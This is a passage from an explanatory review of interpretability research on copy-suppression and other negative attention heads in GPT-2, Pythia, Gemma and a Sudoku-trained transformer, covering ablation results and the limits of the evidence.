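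The OV part then reduces each remaining vector to its component along the attended token's unembedding vector, and keeps that component only if it is negative. This removes almost all of the vector's 768 dimensions, and what is left can only lower the attended token's logit.

When the head's output has a negative component along the attended token's unembedding vector, the OV part preserves the head's direct effect on that token but changes its effect on other tokens. In the earlier toy example, the head wrote (−1.5, −1), and the unembedding vectors were (1, 0.5) for "love" and (−0.4, 0.6) for "war". The component of the head's output along "love" is (−1.6, −0.8). This still lowers the logit of "love" by 2, but it raises the logit of "war" by 0.16, whereas the full output left it unchanged.

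The score compares this ablation with removing the head's direct effect completely. Both comparisons use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are identical:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average divergence between the model's normal predictions and its predictions under CSPA. D_MA is the same average when mean ablation replaces the head's whole direct contribution. If mean ablation gave a divergence of 0.1 and CSPA gave 0.023, the score would be 77%.

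| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only which tokens the head can act on (QK part) | 95.2% |
| Only what it can write (OV part) | 81.1% |
| Both (CSPA) | 76.9% |

Most of the missing 23% comes from what the head writes, since the OV part of CSPA alone loses 19% and the QK part alone loses 5%. Related word forms probably account for some of this loss. For example, when the head attends to "prisons" and mainly lowers "prison", CSPA keeps only the component along "prisons", which underestimates the effect on "prison".

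CSPA scores higher on completions where the head matters more. McDougall and colleagues sorted the completions into 100 equal groups by how much mean-ablating the head changed the predictions. In the group with the largest change, CSPA scored 88.1%.

### What the 76.9% depends on

A different measure gives a much lower figure. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so changes to unlikely tokens barely affect it. Suppose the actual next word has a probability of 0.2% in the normal run and 0.1% after an ablation. The loss at that position rises by a large amount, 0.69, but if the other probabilities keep their proportions, the KL divergence is only about 0.0004. CSPA is likely to miss such cases because it acts only on words to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

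McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with the loss. The average change in loss gives a score of 82%, which seems to confirm the main result, although errors can cancel in an average. If CSPA makes the loss 0.1 too high at one position and 0.1 too low at the next, its average error is zero. When the team used the absolute change in loss at each position, which prevents this canceling, the score fell to 45%. On average, CSPA changed the loss at individual positions by more than half as much as removing the head's direct effect did.

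They attribute the low figure to the many positions where the head isn't very useful. In the 1% of completions with the largest effects, the score on absolute loss is 73.3%. This supports copy suppression as the explanation for the head's largest effects, but much of its smaller, more common influence on the loss remains unexplained.

Head 10.7 reduces the loss on average, but it makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better. This isn't unusual for GPT-2 Small, where most heads in layers 9 to 11 have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions.

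McDougall and colleagues also applied the same procedure to the other heads in layers 9 to 11. Many scored above 50%, including heads not known to suppress copying. Any head that acts mainly on a few strongly predicted words might score fairly well, whatever else it does. Head 10.7's score of 76.9% was the highest, which is good evidence that the description fits it best, but not all of that score is specific to copy suppression.

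The 95.2% for the QK part comes from an ablation that keeps the model's real attention weights and discards only the vectors from words with low predicted probabilities. It shows that nearly all of the head's effect comes from attending to words the model already predicts. It doesn't show why the head attends to them, because the real weights already include the influence of everything in the query.

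### What else is in the query?

McDougall and colleagues ran a stricter test of that cause. They recalculated the head's attention score for each word in the context, using only the part of the stream at the current position that lies along that word's unembedding vector. The only thing at that position that could then affect the score for "love" was how strongly the stream predicted "love". They left the head's OV circuit intact, so any loss came from changing the attention.

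This recovered only 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence. So prediction alone, in the simple form the weight table suggests, is a poor guide to how much the head attends to each word in real text.

The biggest failures involved proper nouns and similar words. The head's highest attention went to a capitalised word nine times as often in the full model as in the restricted version. The team then let the score for a word also depend on predictions of its related forms, and trained a scaling factor and an offset for each token in the vocabulary. With these changes, the recovered effect rose to 61%.

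Some of that improvement comes from fitting. The adjustment adds about 100,000 trained numbers that make the restricted head generally attend more to certain words, without explaining why. The 61% comes from text not used for training, so it is not just memorisation, but it is weaker support for the mechanism than 61% from the weights alone would be.

After the adjustments, 57 of 6,000 cases still differed substantially from the original model. In 39 of them, the full model attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the method was missing cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing a different job. That is plausible, but hard to reconcile with their statement that the test clearly shows the head has other important functions.

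Part of the difficulty is on the key side. In the completions where the head was most useful, the team took the two words it attended to most, excluding the start-of-text marker, and restricted each word's key to its effective embedding. Attention weight fell by a median of 0.09, a large drop given the average weight of 0.21. The team then built a better key by running the model with each position attending only to itself and the start marker, which includes later processing of the word but excludes its context. With this key, the median drop was 0.06. The key seems to contain more than the effective embedding captures, and some of the difference comes from the surrounding text.

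The query side is more puzzling. Any query input can be split into a part along the predicted word's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on that word's logit when the logit lens is applied at that point, but removing it often greatly reduced the head's attention to that word.

The Mary-and-John sentences show the problem more precisely. The attention score is a sum over pairs of query and key contributions, so the team could measure which pairs make the head attend more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The largest contributions came from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 on the query side and the first MLP layer on the key side, as copy suppression predicts. But when the team split each name mover's contribution into parts parallel and perpendicular to the unembedding vector of "Mary", the perpendicular part mattered slightly more for both name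 movers.

The part of head 9.9's output along the unembedding vector does have a causal effect. Adding more of it to the input for head 10.7's query increased attention to "Mary". In a separate experiment, replacing the name movers' output in head 10.7's input with output from sentences about other names left the head attending to "Mary" only 0.08 more than to the first "John". So the name movers do control where head 10.7 attends on this task, but partly through a signal other than the prediction itself.

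McDougall and colleagues argue against the idea that the unknown signal means the head has a second job. If the head sometimes attended to a word for an unrelated reason, the perpendicular part should sometimes be enough to maintain its attention without the part along the unembedding vector. They rarely found such cases. The two parts tended to matter in the same places, as expected if both belonged to the same mechanism. The survey by Kissane and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because they don't list head 10.7 among the notable heads, and they regard even an apparent single role as weak evidence.

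*Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* trained two sparse dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, to reproduce the attention patterns of whole layers in GPT-2 Small, and then looked for the pairs of query and key directions that mattered. On the name task, the same pair was the most active for head 10.7 and for name mover 10.0. Its key direction responds to names, and its query direction appears to respond to prepositions and conjunctions, which a name might follow.

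Such a signal would indicate that a name is likely to come next, but not which one. It could be part of the missing query component and might help explain why the restricted tests did so badly on capitalised words. This connection is speculative, because the study describes its results as preliminary and interprets each direction from the examples that activate it most. The study also did not compare the query direction with the perpendicular component that McDougall and colleagues measured.

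## What is anti-induction, and do other models have copy-suppressing heads?

If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B, while an anti-induction head lowers it. In a companion post to the copy-suppression paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing give the example of a text that contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack". An anti-induction head attends from the second "Barack" to "Obama" and makes "Obama" less likely as the next word.

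Researchers first saw anti-induction heads in models much larger than GPT-2 Small. If copy suppression explains these heads, it is probably common across models. Otherwise, most of what is known about copy suppression still comes from GPT-2 Small.

### Induction on random tokens

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed its earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens rules out heads that simply attend to any plausible next word. In ordinary text, such a head might attend to "Obama" without having matched "Barack".

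They scored prefix matching by repeating a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and measuring how much of a head's attention went to the token that induction would predict. They scored copying separately, by measuring how much the head's direct output raised the logit of the attended token, as a share of all the logit increases it produced in the sample, and rescaling the result to run from −1 to 1.

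Heads that score high on prefix matching usually score high on copying too. But in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads with a high prefix-matching score and a negative copying score. They called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among the study's unexplained curiosities. Their series, which Anthropic trained for its own research, has two models that deep, one with 24 layers and 2.7 billion parameters and the other with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

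A negative copying score is only limited evidence of suppression. The score is meant to pick out the logits that a head raises, so it sets every below-average contribution to zero. A head that strongly lowers the attended token's logit therefore gets the same score, −1, as one that lowers it only slightly below the average. Olsson and colleagues also ran no ablations on the large models, because the computation required rises steeply with model size. Their results show an unusual pattern of attention and output, but not how much it affects the models' predictions.

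### Prefix matching or copy suppression?

Suppose the random tokens so far are "lamp river seven green lamp". Induction heads predict "river". An anti-induction head attends to "river" and lowers that token's logit, which it could do in two quite different ways.

An anti-induction head might match the prefix itself, as an induction head does, using the information that a previous-token head wrote at "river". It would then differ from an induction head only in its OV circuit, which would lower the attended token's logit instead of raising it.

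Or it might be a copy-suppression head, which attends to "river" because the induction heads have already put a prediction of "river" into the residual stream. Such a head never looks for "lamp", but it does need the induction heads to come first. In GPT-2 Small, the induction heads in the Mary-and-John circuit are in layers 5 and 6, well before head 10.7. In Anthropic's 24-layer and 40-layer models, most induction heads are in the first half of the network, which leaves room for copy suppression after them.

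The prefix-matching and copying scores can't separate these explanations, because either kind of head attends to "river" and lowers its logit. Researchers could separate them by removing the induction heads' output from the anti-induction head's query. A copy-suppression head would then attend to "river" much less, while a prefix-matching head would attend to it as before. A sharper test would be to replace the induction heads' output with their output from another run in which they predict "green", leaving everything else unchanged. Attention should then move to "green" if the head responds to predictions, and stay on "river" if it matches prefixes.

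Removing the previous-token heads would be less informative. The induction heads would often stop predicting "river", so a copy-suppression head and a prefix-matching head could both stop suppressing it. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second way of doing induction, in which a head uses the position of the earlier "lamp" to attend to the next token. A head that worked this way wouldn't need the previous-token heads.

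Neither Olsson and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues report the prediction swap on repeated random tokens, and this seems to be a gap in the literature. The closest result comes from the Mary-and-John sentences, where head 10.7 largely stopped favouring "Mary" when its input from the name movers was taken from sentences about other people. That makes copy suppression the more likely explanation for 10.7's behaviour on random tokens, but it isn't evidence about the heads in Anthropic's models.

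### How closely the two behaviours go together

McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families, including GPT-2 and Pythia, for anti-induction on repeated random tokens and for copy suppression on the Mary-and-John sentences. The copy-suppression score is how much a head lowers the logit of the indirect object, "Mary". Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small ranked first on each.

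The two tests share no names or grammar, but in both, the right answer appears earlier in the text and the model is already predicting it.

The Mary-and-John result also makes prefix matching an unlikely explanation for these heads. The last word of the example sentence is "to", which also occurs earlier in "went to the store". A head that only matched prefixes would attend from the final "to" to "the", not to "Mary". A head could still match prefixes on random tokens and attend to "Mary" through a different mechanism, but it is simpler to explain both results by saying that the head responds to predictions.

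However, the correlation holds in the region where both scores are positive, which excludes any head that suppresses on one test and copies on the other. If there are many such heads, anti-induction and copy suppression occur separately more often than the correlation suggests. The copy-suppression score also measures only how much a head lowers "Mary", so it would mostly miss a head that lowers "John", such as the one in GPT-2 Medium.

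### Other heads in the GPT-2 family

The companion post says that head 11.10 in GPT-2 Small also performs copy suppression, "to a lesser extent". The post applies the 76.9% figure to both 10.7 and 11.10, but the paper reports it only for 10.7.

McDougall and colleagues ran all 384 heads of GPT-2 Medium (24 layers of 16) through the weight test they had used on head 10.7's attention. The test uses the model's weights, without any input sentences, to check whether a predicted token attracts attention to its own earlier copy. The two heads that stood out most also suppress in practice, as they were among the three most negative heads on the Mary-and-John sentences. Two heads picked at random would both be among those three about once in 25,000 tries, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

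This is good evidence that copy suppression isn't unique to GPT-2 Small, but it shows only where the heads attend. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models. In the post, they add that no other head looked as clean as 10.7 when they projected its output onto the unembedding vectors. Copy-suppressing heads in larger models may use additional directions, as 10.7 seems to do on the query side.

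Head 19.1 of the same model is a different kind of negative head. It attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* used path patching and found that this head contributed the most to the logit difference.

Head 19.1 probably doesn't do copy suppression the way 10.7 does. The name movers in GPT-2 Medium promote "Mary", so a head that suppressed their prediction would attend to "Mary". The heads that most affect 19.1's queries are 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, none of which the study lists as name movers. Heads 16.0 and 18.2 have no obvious attention pattern. Head 19.1 might be responding to some other component that predicts "John", but the path-patching results don't settle this. The researchers suggest that a larger model may be able to steer its positive and negative heads separately, whereas in GPT-2 Small both kinds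 attend to "Mary".

They also looked at head 19.1 on a task with no names. The prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answers with one of the three colours but is right only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 has little effect on this task. It puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% on the colour words.

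When the researchers forced the head to attend equally to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. Its OV circuit evidently suppresses colours as well as names. The researchers had to know the right answer to direct the attention, so the experiment shows only what the head's output can do when its attention is set by hand.

The distinction between suppressing a token and steering attention is also less clear in GPT-2 Medium. Of its three S-inhibition heads, only 12.3 writes against the name it attends to. It appears both to steer the name movers away from "John" and to lower the logit of "John" directly.

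### Pythia and the Stanford models

Using the same two behavioural scores, McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, though it was weaker. Unlike GPT-2, these models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Neither dropout nor a shared matrix is therefore necessary for such heads to form. Still, the strongest negative heads the team found were in GPT-2 Small and in GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained from scratch, all of which use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

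*Copying Before Suppression* tests individual heads in three fully trained Pythia models. The researchers replaced each head's output with its average, one head at a time, and selected the head in each model whose replacement reduced the logit difference most. The table shows how the selected heads behave on sentences like the Mary-and-John example. The projection measures how far the head's output points towards "John" (negative values lower the logit for "John"), and accuracy is how often the model still prefers "Mary" to "John" after the replacement.

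| Model | Head | Attention to the second "John" | Projection on "John" | Fall in logit difference when replaced | Accuracy after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8.9 | 93% | −6.22 | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia-410M | 12.12 | 34% | −2.10 | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia-1B | 11.0 | 53% | −7.27 | 1.59 | 99% |

All three heads resemble 19.1 of GPT-2 Medium more than 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, since they lower the wrong name. The selection method guaranteed this, because a head that lowers "Mary" reduces the logit difference. Replacing such a head would tend to raise the difference, so the method would not select it. The results therefore can't show whether Pythia also has heads like 10.7.

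It is also unclear how these heads work. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small attend to the same second "John" and work by steering other heads. The Pythia heads clearly write against "John", but the replacement measures their total effect, so some of the fall may come from steering. The attention figures also don't show whether the heads attend to "John" because the name has occurred twice or because earlier layers are predicting it. It would be copy suppression only if they were responding to the prediction, and the prediction swap could test that here as well.

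In the same study, replacing the suppressing heads reduced the logit difference by 1.93 in one Stanford GPT-2 model and 1.51 in another. The main suppressing head differed between the two models, so a suppressor found at a particular layer and head number in one GPT-2 model won't necessarily be there in another training run.

A label such as "negative name mover" might be only approximate if it rests on one task. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* re-examined a 14-head circuit for the name task in Pythia-160M, using roles that Tigges and colleagues had assigned in 2024. They had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head, but in 150 examples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

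### Evidence from larger models

Evidence for copy-suppressing heads in larger models is thin. *Copying Before Suppression* includes Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and OLMo-1B from the Allen Institute for AI. In the largest Pythia models and OLMo, however, the researchers intervened on the repeated name or on the whole residual stream at its position. Those experiments show that information at the second "John" matters, but they don't identify any head that lowers the logit for "John".

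The only evidence for Llama, Meta's family of open models, is a remark in the companion post. McDougall and colleagues write that they "continually found" heads whose OV matrices had mostly negative eigenvalues, but they give no figures. Such a head tends to write the opposite of whatever it reads. A copy-suppression head would do this, but so would a head that erases old information from the residual stream, the "memory management" that Elhage and colleagues suspected in other models. Telling them apart would require evidence about where the Llama heads attend and whether their attention follows the model's predictions.

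## Which heads suppress answers on other tasks?

Since 2024, researchers have found heads that lower an answer's score in few-shot prompts, factual questions, negated questions and Sudoku. Copy suppression explains such a head only if the answer is already in the prompt and the head attends to it because earlier layers predict it. Only one of the cases below clearly meets both conditions.

### Writers and cancellers in few-shot prompts

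A few-shot prompt gives a model several worked examples of a task, followed by a new case to complete. Some attention heads carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. Researchers can sum these heads' average outputs to make a "function vector". Inserting the antonym vector while the model processes a prompt with no antonym examples can make it produce antonyms.

Heads that carry the task might be expected to help with it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, reports that they split into two groups with opposite effects. "Writers" support the right answer and "cancellers" work against it. (This is Han-yu Wang, not the Kevin Wang of the Mary-and-John study.)

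The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,". The hidden rule in this example labels a pair A if its sum is above 7, so the right answer is A. One family of rules compares the numbers with a threshold or with each other, and the other depends on whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Pairing each model with each family gives six settings.

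Wang first measured each head's direct effect on the logit difference between the right and wrong labels, then subtracted its average effect when the example labels were shuffled. This picks out heads that respond to how the examples are labelled. Wang also included the heads with the largest raw effects, which gave 20 to 30 candidates per setting.

The next step compared pairs of prompts that ended in the same query but followed different rules. Path patching measured how far each head's direct path to the output moved the model towards the answer under the original rule. A head that accounted for at least 5% of the change was called a writer, and one that pushed at least 5% the other way was called a canceller. This produced 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments. The canceller assignments cover 18 different heads, because nine heads were cancellers for both rule families.

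Wang then zero-ablated each group on 500 new prompts per setting.

| Model and rules | Logit difference, writers removed | Logit difference, cancellers removed | Logit difference, both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, threshold | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| 1B, threshold | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| 1.4B, threshold | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
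| 410M, divisibility | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
| 1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| 1.4B, divisibility | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The logit columns show changes from the intact model. The direction of these changes is the same in every setting and held on five further random splits of the prompts. In Pythia-410M on the threshold rules, the two groups' effects cancel almost exactly, so removing both groups together would have made it look as if neither mattered.

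However, these models are barely better than chance at the task, choosing the right one of two labels 55% to 61% of the time, so the cancellers oppose an answer that the models hardly favour. The accuracy results also depend on the type of ablation. When Wang replaced each writer's output with its average, accuracy on the divisibility rules rose in all three models, by up to 8.8 points, although the average logit difference fell. The names "writer" and "canceller" describe the heads' effect on the average logit difference better than their effect on accuracy.

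It is also unclear how many of these heads are function-vector heads in the usual sense. The standard method selects heads whose average output restores the right answer in prompts with corrupted labels. Wang did not use this method, which may well miss the cancelling heads because it selects heads that help.

### What makes a canceller "content-driven"?

Writers put 34% to 52% of their attention on the labels in the examples, and cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less there. Cancellers put 15% to 29% on the commas and spaces that separate the items, compared with 4% to 17% for writers. This might suggest that cancellers respond to the layout of the prompt and always write much the same thing.

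To check, Wang split each head's output by the position it came from and measured how much each position contributed for or against the right label. Wang calls 20 of the 27 canceller assignments content-driven because the examples and the query together contributed more, in absolute size, than the separators and the start-of-text marker.

The result is compatible with the attention figures because a separator can receive a lot of attention and still add little in the direction that distinguishes A from B. But the criterion is loose, since a head passes even if content only just outweighs layout. Six of the seven assignments that fail it belong to three heads that appear under both rule families.

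A second experiment gives firmer evidence for the strongest canceller in each setting. Wang kept each head's attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among the positions, so each weight applied to the wrong content. This removed 52% to 83% of the head's negative contribution. In head 11.4 of Pythia-410M, almost all of the negative contribution came from the example labels.

Copy suppression could explain the behavior of head 11.4. The right label usually appears among the examples, and the head attends to the labels and suppresses the right one. In 23 of the 27 canceller assignments, there is also a writer in an earlier layer that could supply the prediction to suppress. But the shuffling experiment held attention fixed, so it can't show whether a prediction made the head attend to the labels.

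The same heads' behaviour on other tasks fits copy suppression less well. When Wang removed Pythia-410M's cancellers on prompts about countries' capitals, the right answer's logit rose by 0.14 for one rule family's cancellers and 0.23 for the other's. The capital would not normally be in the prompt, so a copy-suppression head would have no earlier copy to attend to. On antonyms, removing the cancellers from the threshold rules lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56, so the group was supporting the answer. Suppressing other words in the prompt could make the right antonym more probable, but would not raise its logit much.

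### Facts against a false context

Copy suppression does much better on a task where the prompt contradicts something the model has learned. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-2 Small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with the fact, "Apple", or copy "Google" from the false statement. It gave the copied word a higher probability than the factual one in 96% of the prompts.

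They measured every head's direct effect on the logits of the two words. Two heads stood out for favouring the fact: 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers. Together they accounted for about 70% of the contributions favouring the fact over the copied word. The heads that pushed hardest for "Google" included the three name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. The model therefore seems to use much of the same machinery on this prompt as on the Mary-and-John sentences, with "Google" in place of "Mary".

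Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend mainly to "Google", the rival answer, and lower its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the model. Their contribution to "Apple", the correct answer, is below the average for their layers, so they favor it only by suppressing "Google". When Ortu and colleagues ablated both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Strengthening the heads had a much larger effect. The researchers multiplied the two heads' attention from the last word to "Google" by five and left all other attention weights unchanged. Factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. Five was the best of the multipliers they tried (2, 5, 10 and 100). In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised factual answers from 30% to 50%.

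Ortu and colleagues link their finding to copy suppression, and the link is convincing for GPT-2 Small. "Google" is in the prompt, other heads promote it, and the heads that lower it are already known to suppress copying. The experiments did not test whether the prediction of "Google" draws the heads' attention, so the evidence for that comes from the earlier work on head 10.7.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and confirmed that the heads favouring the fact work by lowering the copied word. They also found a problem with the data. The original paper says that the models complete every sentence correctly when the false statement is absent, but GPT-2 Small had the right word as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000. On a cleaned set of 6,098 prompts, multiplying the attention by five raised factual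 answers from 5% to 46%. (The replication calls this an "ablation", although it strengthens the heads.)

If the two heads only lower "Google", something else has to supply "Apple". The product name can often supply the answer, since more than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned cars or computers, and most product names in those prompts begin with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" and "Microsoft Office 2007". After the attention boost, the correct answer became more common than the false one for cars, computers and telecoms, but the false one was still more common in every other category.

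Dotsinski and colleagues also followed the false statement with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", so that the model could no longer complete a repeated sentence. GPT-2 Small then gave the factual answer about half the time without any intervention. With the attention boost, only 175 of 4,329 prompts still got the false answer, but about 1,400 got an answer that was neither the fact nor the false word. We would expect this if the heads make a word less likely without recalling a replacement.

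The finding transfers poorly to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model. Dotsinski and colleagues looked for similar heads there with the same method. Disabling the head that most favoured the false word, or boosting the two that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. The function may be spread over more heads in Llama, or projecting outputs onto the vocabulary may be less reliable in that model.

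### Negated questions

Any city except Madrid is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on negated versions of questions they could answer. The models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases.

To study what happens when a model does switch, the researchers used Gemma 3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. They ranked heads by how much negation changed their attention at the last token of the prompt, which selects heads that react to negation regardless of how they affect the answer. They then tested the top-ranked heads on 1,540 questions not used for the ranking.

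In the ordinary question, head 31.13 attends to words such as "Spain" and supports the answer "Madrid". Negating the question reduces the head's attention to those words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model wrongly repeats the original answer, the drop is smaller, from 38.1% to 17.2%.

Yoon and colleagues then ran the negated question but replaced the head's contribution from "Spain" with its contribution in the ordinary question. This raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129 (95% interval 0.102 to 0.158), making that answer about 14% more likely. The effect is reliable, but it reverses less than 1% of the shift that negation causes between the two answers.

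Head 31.13 is therefore not a negative head. It raises "Madrid" less than before, but the experiment doesn't show it lowering "Madrid". It resembles a name mover whose attention the S-inhibition heads have shifted away from a name. Copy suppression would need an earlier "Madrid" to attend to, and the question doesn't contain one. The 0.129 average also includes other questions, some of which came with documents that may have mentioned the answer.

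The researchers traced the steering signal only by groups of layers, so the heads that carry it remain unknown. The effect of "not" first reaches words such as "the capital of", in layers 8 to 11, and then passes to the last token in layers 22 to 25. There it shifts the residual stream in a similar direction for very different questions. Subtracting this direction restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

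Another head, 25.8, looks more like a suppressor. Removing its output made the original answer about 4.3 times as likely and the alternative less likely. But Yoon and colleagues found that its output supports many answers of the requested kind, such as cities in general. The removal measured the head's total effect, including its effect through later components, so those components may be what lowers the original answer's probability.

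Restoring the outputs of all five leading heads to their values without negation reversed 21.4% of the shift between the two answers, compared with 2.1% for random heads in the same layers. Some of the five support the original answer less under negation, while others support the category more, so the 21.4% doesn't measure suppression alone.

### Forbidden words

Unlike a negated question, an instruction such as "Do not use the word Paris" puts the unwanted word into the prompt. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, added instructions like this to 2,500 questions with one-word answers and gave them to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when that word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when it was at least 80%.

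Rana looked at whole layers instead of individual heads. The table gives the direct effect of layer 27, the last layer, on the forbidden word's logit, for questions where the model gave that word a probability of at least 80% without the ban.

| Outcome | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeyed the ban | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Model used the forbidden word | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Attention in the last layers lowers the word more under the ban than without it. But the MLP raises the word by far more than attention lowers it, and most of the difference between success and failure also comes from the MLP. (These figures are from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran all the experiments.)

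Rana used patching to find where the ban's effect builds up, running the prompt with the ban but replacing the residual stream at the answer position with the one from a run without the ban. When the model had obeyed, patching after layer 26 raised the forbidden word's probability by 0.24. Patching after the final layer raised it by 0.38, but that just reproduces the output of the run without the ban. Replacing one layer's attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10, so no single layer's attention accounts for the effect.

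Copy suppression is a possible explanation here. Rana excluded questions that already contained their answer, so the answer appeared only in the instruction banning it. A copy-suppression head could then make "Paris" less likely, whatever effect the words "do not" have.

The attention measurements can't settle this because they average over all the heads in a layer. The mentioned word got about 1% of attention on average in both successes and failures, but one head could easily have attended to it strongly. The mention also gives copying heads a word to copy, which may help explain why the ban made the forbidden word more likely in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes.

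### Digits that a Sudoku rules out

The clearest exclusion heads come from a model trained on Sudoku rather than language. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Its vocabulary has 729 placement tokens, one for each digit in each cell. A Sudoku may not repeat a digit within a row, column or 3×3 box.

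At the end of the Sudoku clues, many heads in the middle layers attended, on average, mostly to a single box or to three neighbouring rows or columns. For example, if a head covers columns 4 to 6 and column 4 already has a 5, the head lowers the logit of 5 for every cell in column 4. It slightly raises that logit throughout columns 5 and 6 if they have no 5 yet.

Kniazev and Fijalkow mean-ablated three such heads, one at a time, and measured the logits of illegal placements. As a control, they took the same measurement in a region of the same type that the head did not specialise in. They number heads from one.

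| Head | Region | Change in illegal placements' logits | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| 5.8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| 6.3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

Ablating a head made illegal moves more likely only in that head's own region. The control was needed to check whether ablation had made the model worse at the rules in general.

Copy suppression is a poor explanation for this pattern. If the clue is a 5 in row 1 of column 4, the head also lowers the tokens for a 5 in rows 2 to 9 of the same column, which are not in the prompt. Two placements that share a row and a digit have unembedding vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.2, so writing against the clue's own token would lower its neighbours a little, much as head 10.7 lowers related word forms. But this would affect the clue's row, column and box alike, and it would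 not make the head raise digits that are absent.

The model also represents the rule in a form that its later layers use. Kniazev and Fijalkow found directions in the residual stream for facts such as "there is a 5 in column 4". They edited these directions so that the digit the model was about to place in a cell appeared to be in that cell's row, column and box already. At layer 4, this lowered the logit for the intended placement by about 25, and the model nearly always chose a different move. They could not fully explain how the heads come to attend to their regions.

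### General suppressors and exclusion rules

To distinguish a general suppressor from a head that applies a task's own rule, one can keep the word in the prompt but change the rule so that it no longer excludes the word. A general suppressor should still suppress the word, while a head that applies the rule should stop.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 look like general suppressors by this test. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with "Fact Check", "Verify", "Review", "Validate" or "Assess". Boosting the heads' attention raised the share of factual answers under every opening word, to between 31% and 50%, so the heads suppressed the copied word each time. They also make "Mary" less likely when "Mary" is the right answer, which would not be expected of heads that check facts.

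The Sudoku heads apply a rule, since their effect on a digit changes sign depending on whether that digit is already in the column. But this model was trained only on Sudoku, so its heads are weak evidence about whether a language model would develop a head dedicated to a single kind of exclusion.

Negation in Gemma is an intermediate case. The change in head 31.13 depends on the word "not", as an exclusion rule would require. Such a rule would also have to depend on which answer the question excludes, but Yoon and colleagues found that the model tends to promote the same alternative within a category whichever answer is excluded. When that alternative is itself the excluded answer, the model is especially likely to repeat it.

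The cancellers fit neither description. Their task has no rule that excludes a label. They kept their opposing effect when Wang moved them between the two rule families, but one group supported the answer on antonyms, so "canceller" is best read as a description of what a head does on a particular task.

For forbidden words, we lack the comparison that would distinguish copy suppression from following the instruction. It would test the prompt "Do not use the word Paris" against "Use the word Paris" and against a sentence that mentions Paris for an unrelated reason. If late attention suppressed "Paris" equally in all three, the likely cause would be copy suppression, but if it did so only under the ban, the model would be applying the instruction.

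## Which neurons push tokens down?

Some neurons in the MLP layers also lower the logits of particular tokens. A suppressing head such as 10.7 in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of whichever token it attends to, so its target changes from text to text. A neuron writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so its direct effect always falls on the same tokens in the same proportions.

If w_out is the neuron's output vector and W_U is the unembedding matrix, then, ignoring the rescaling before the logits:

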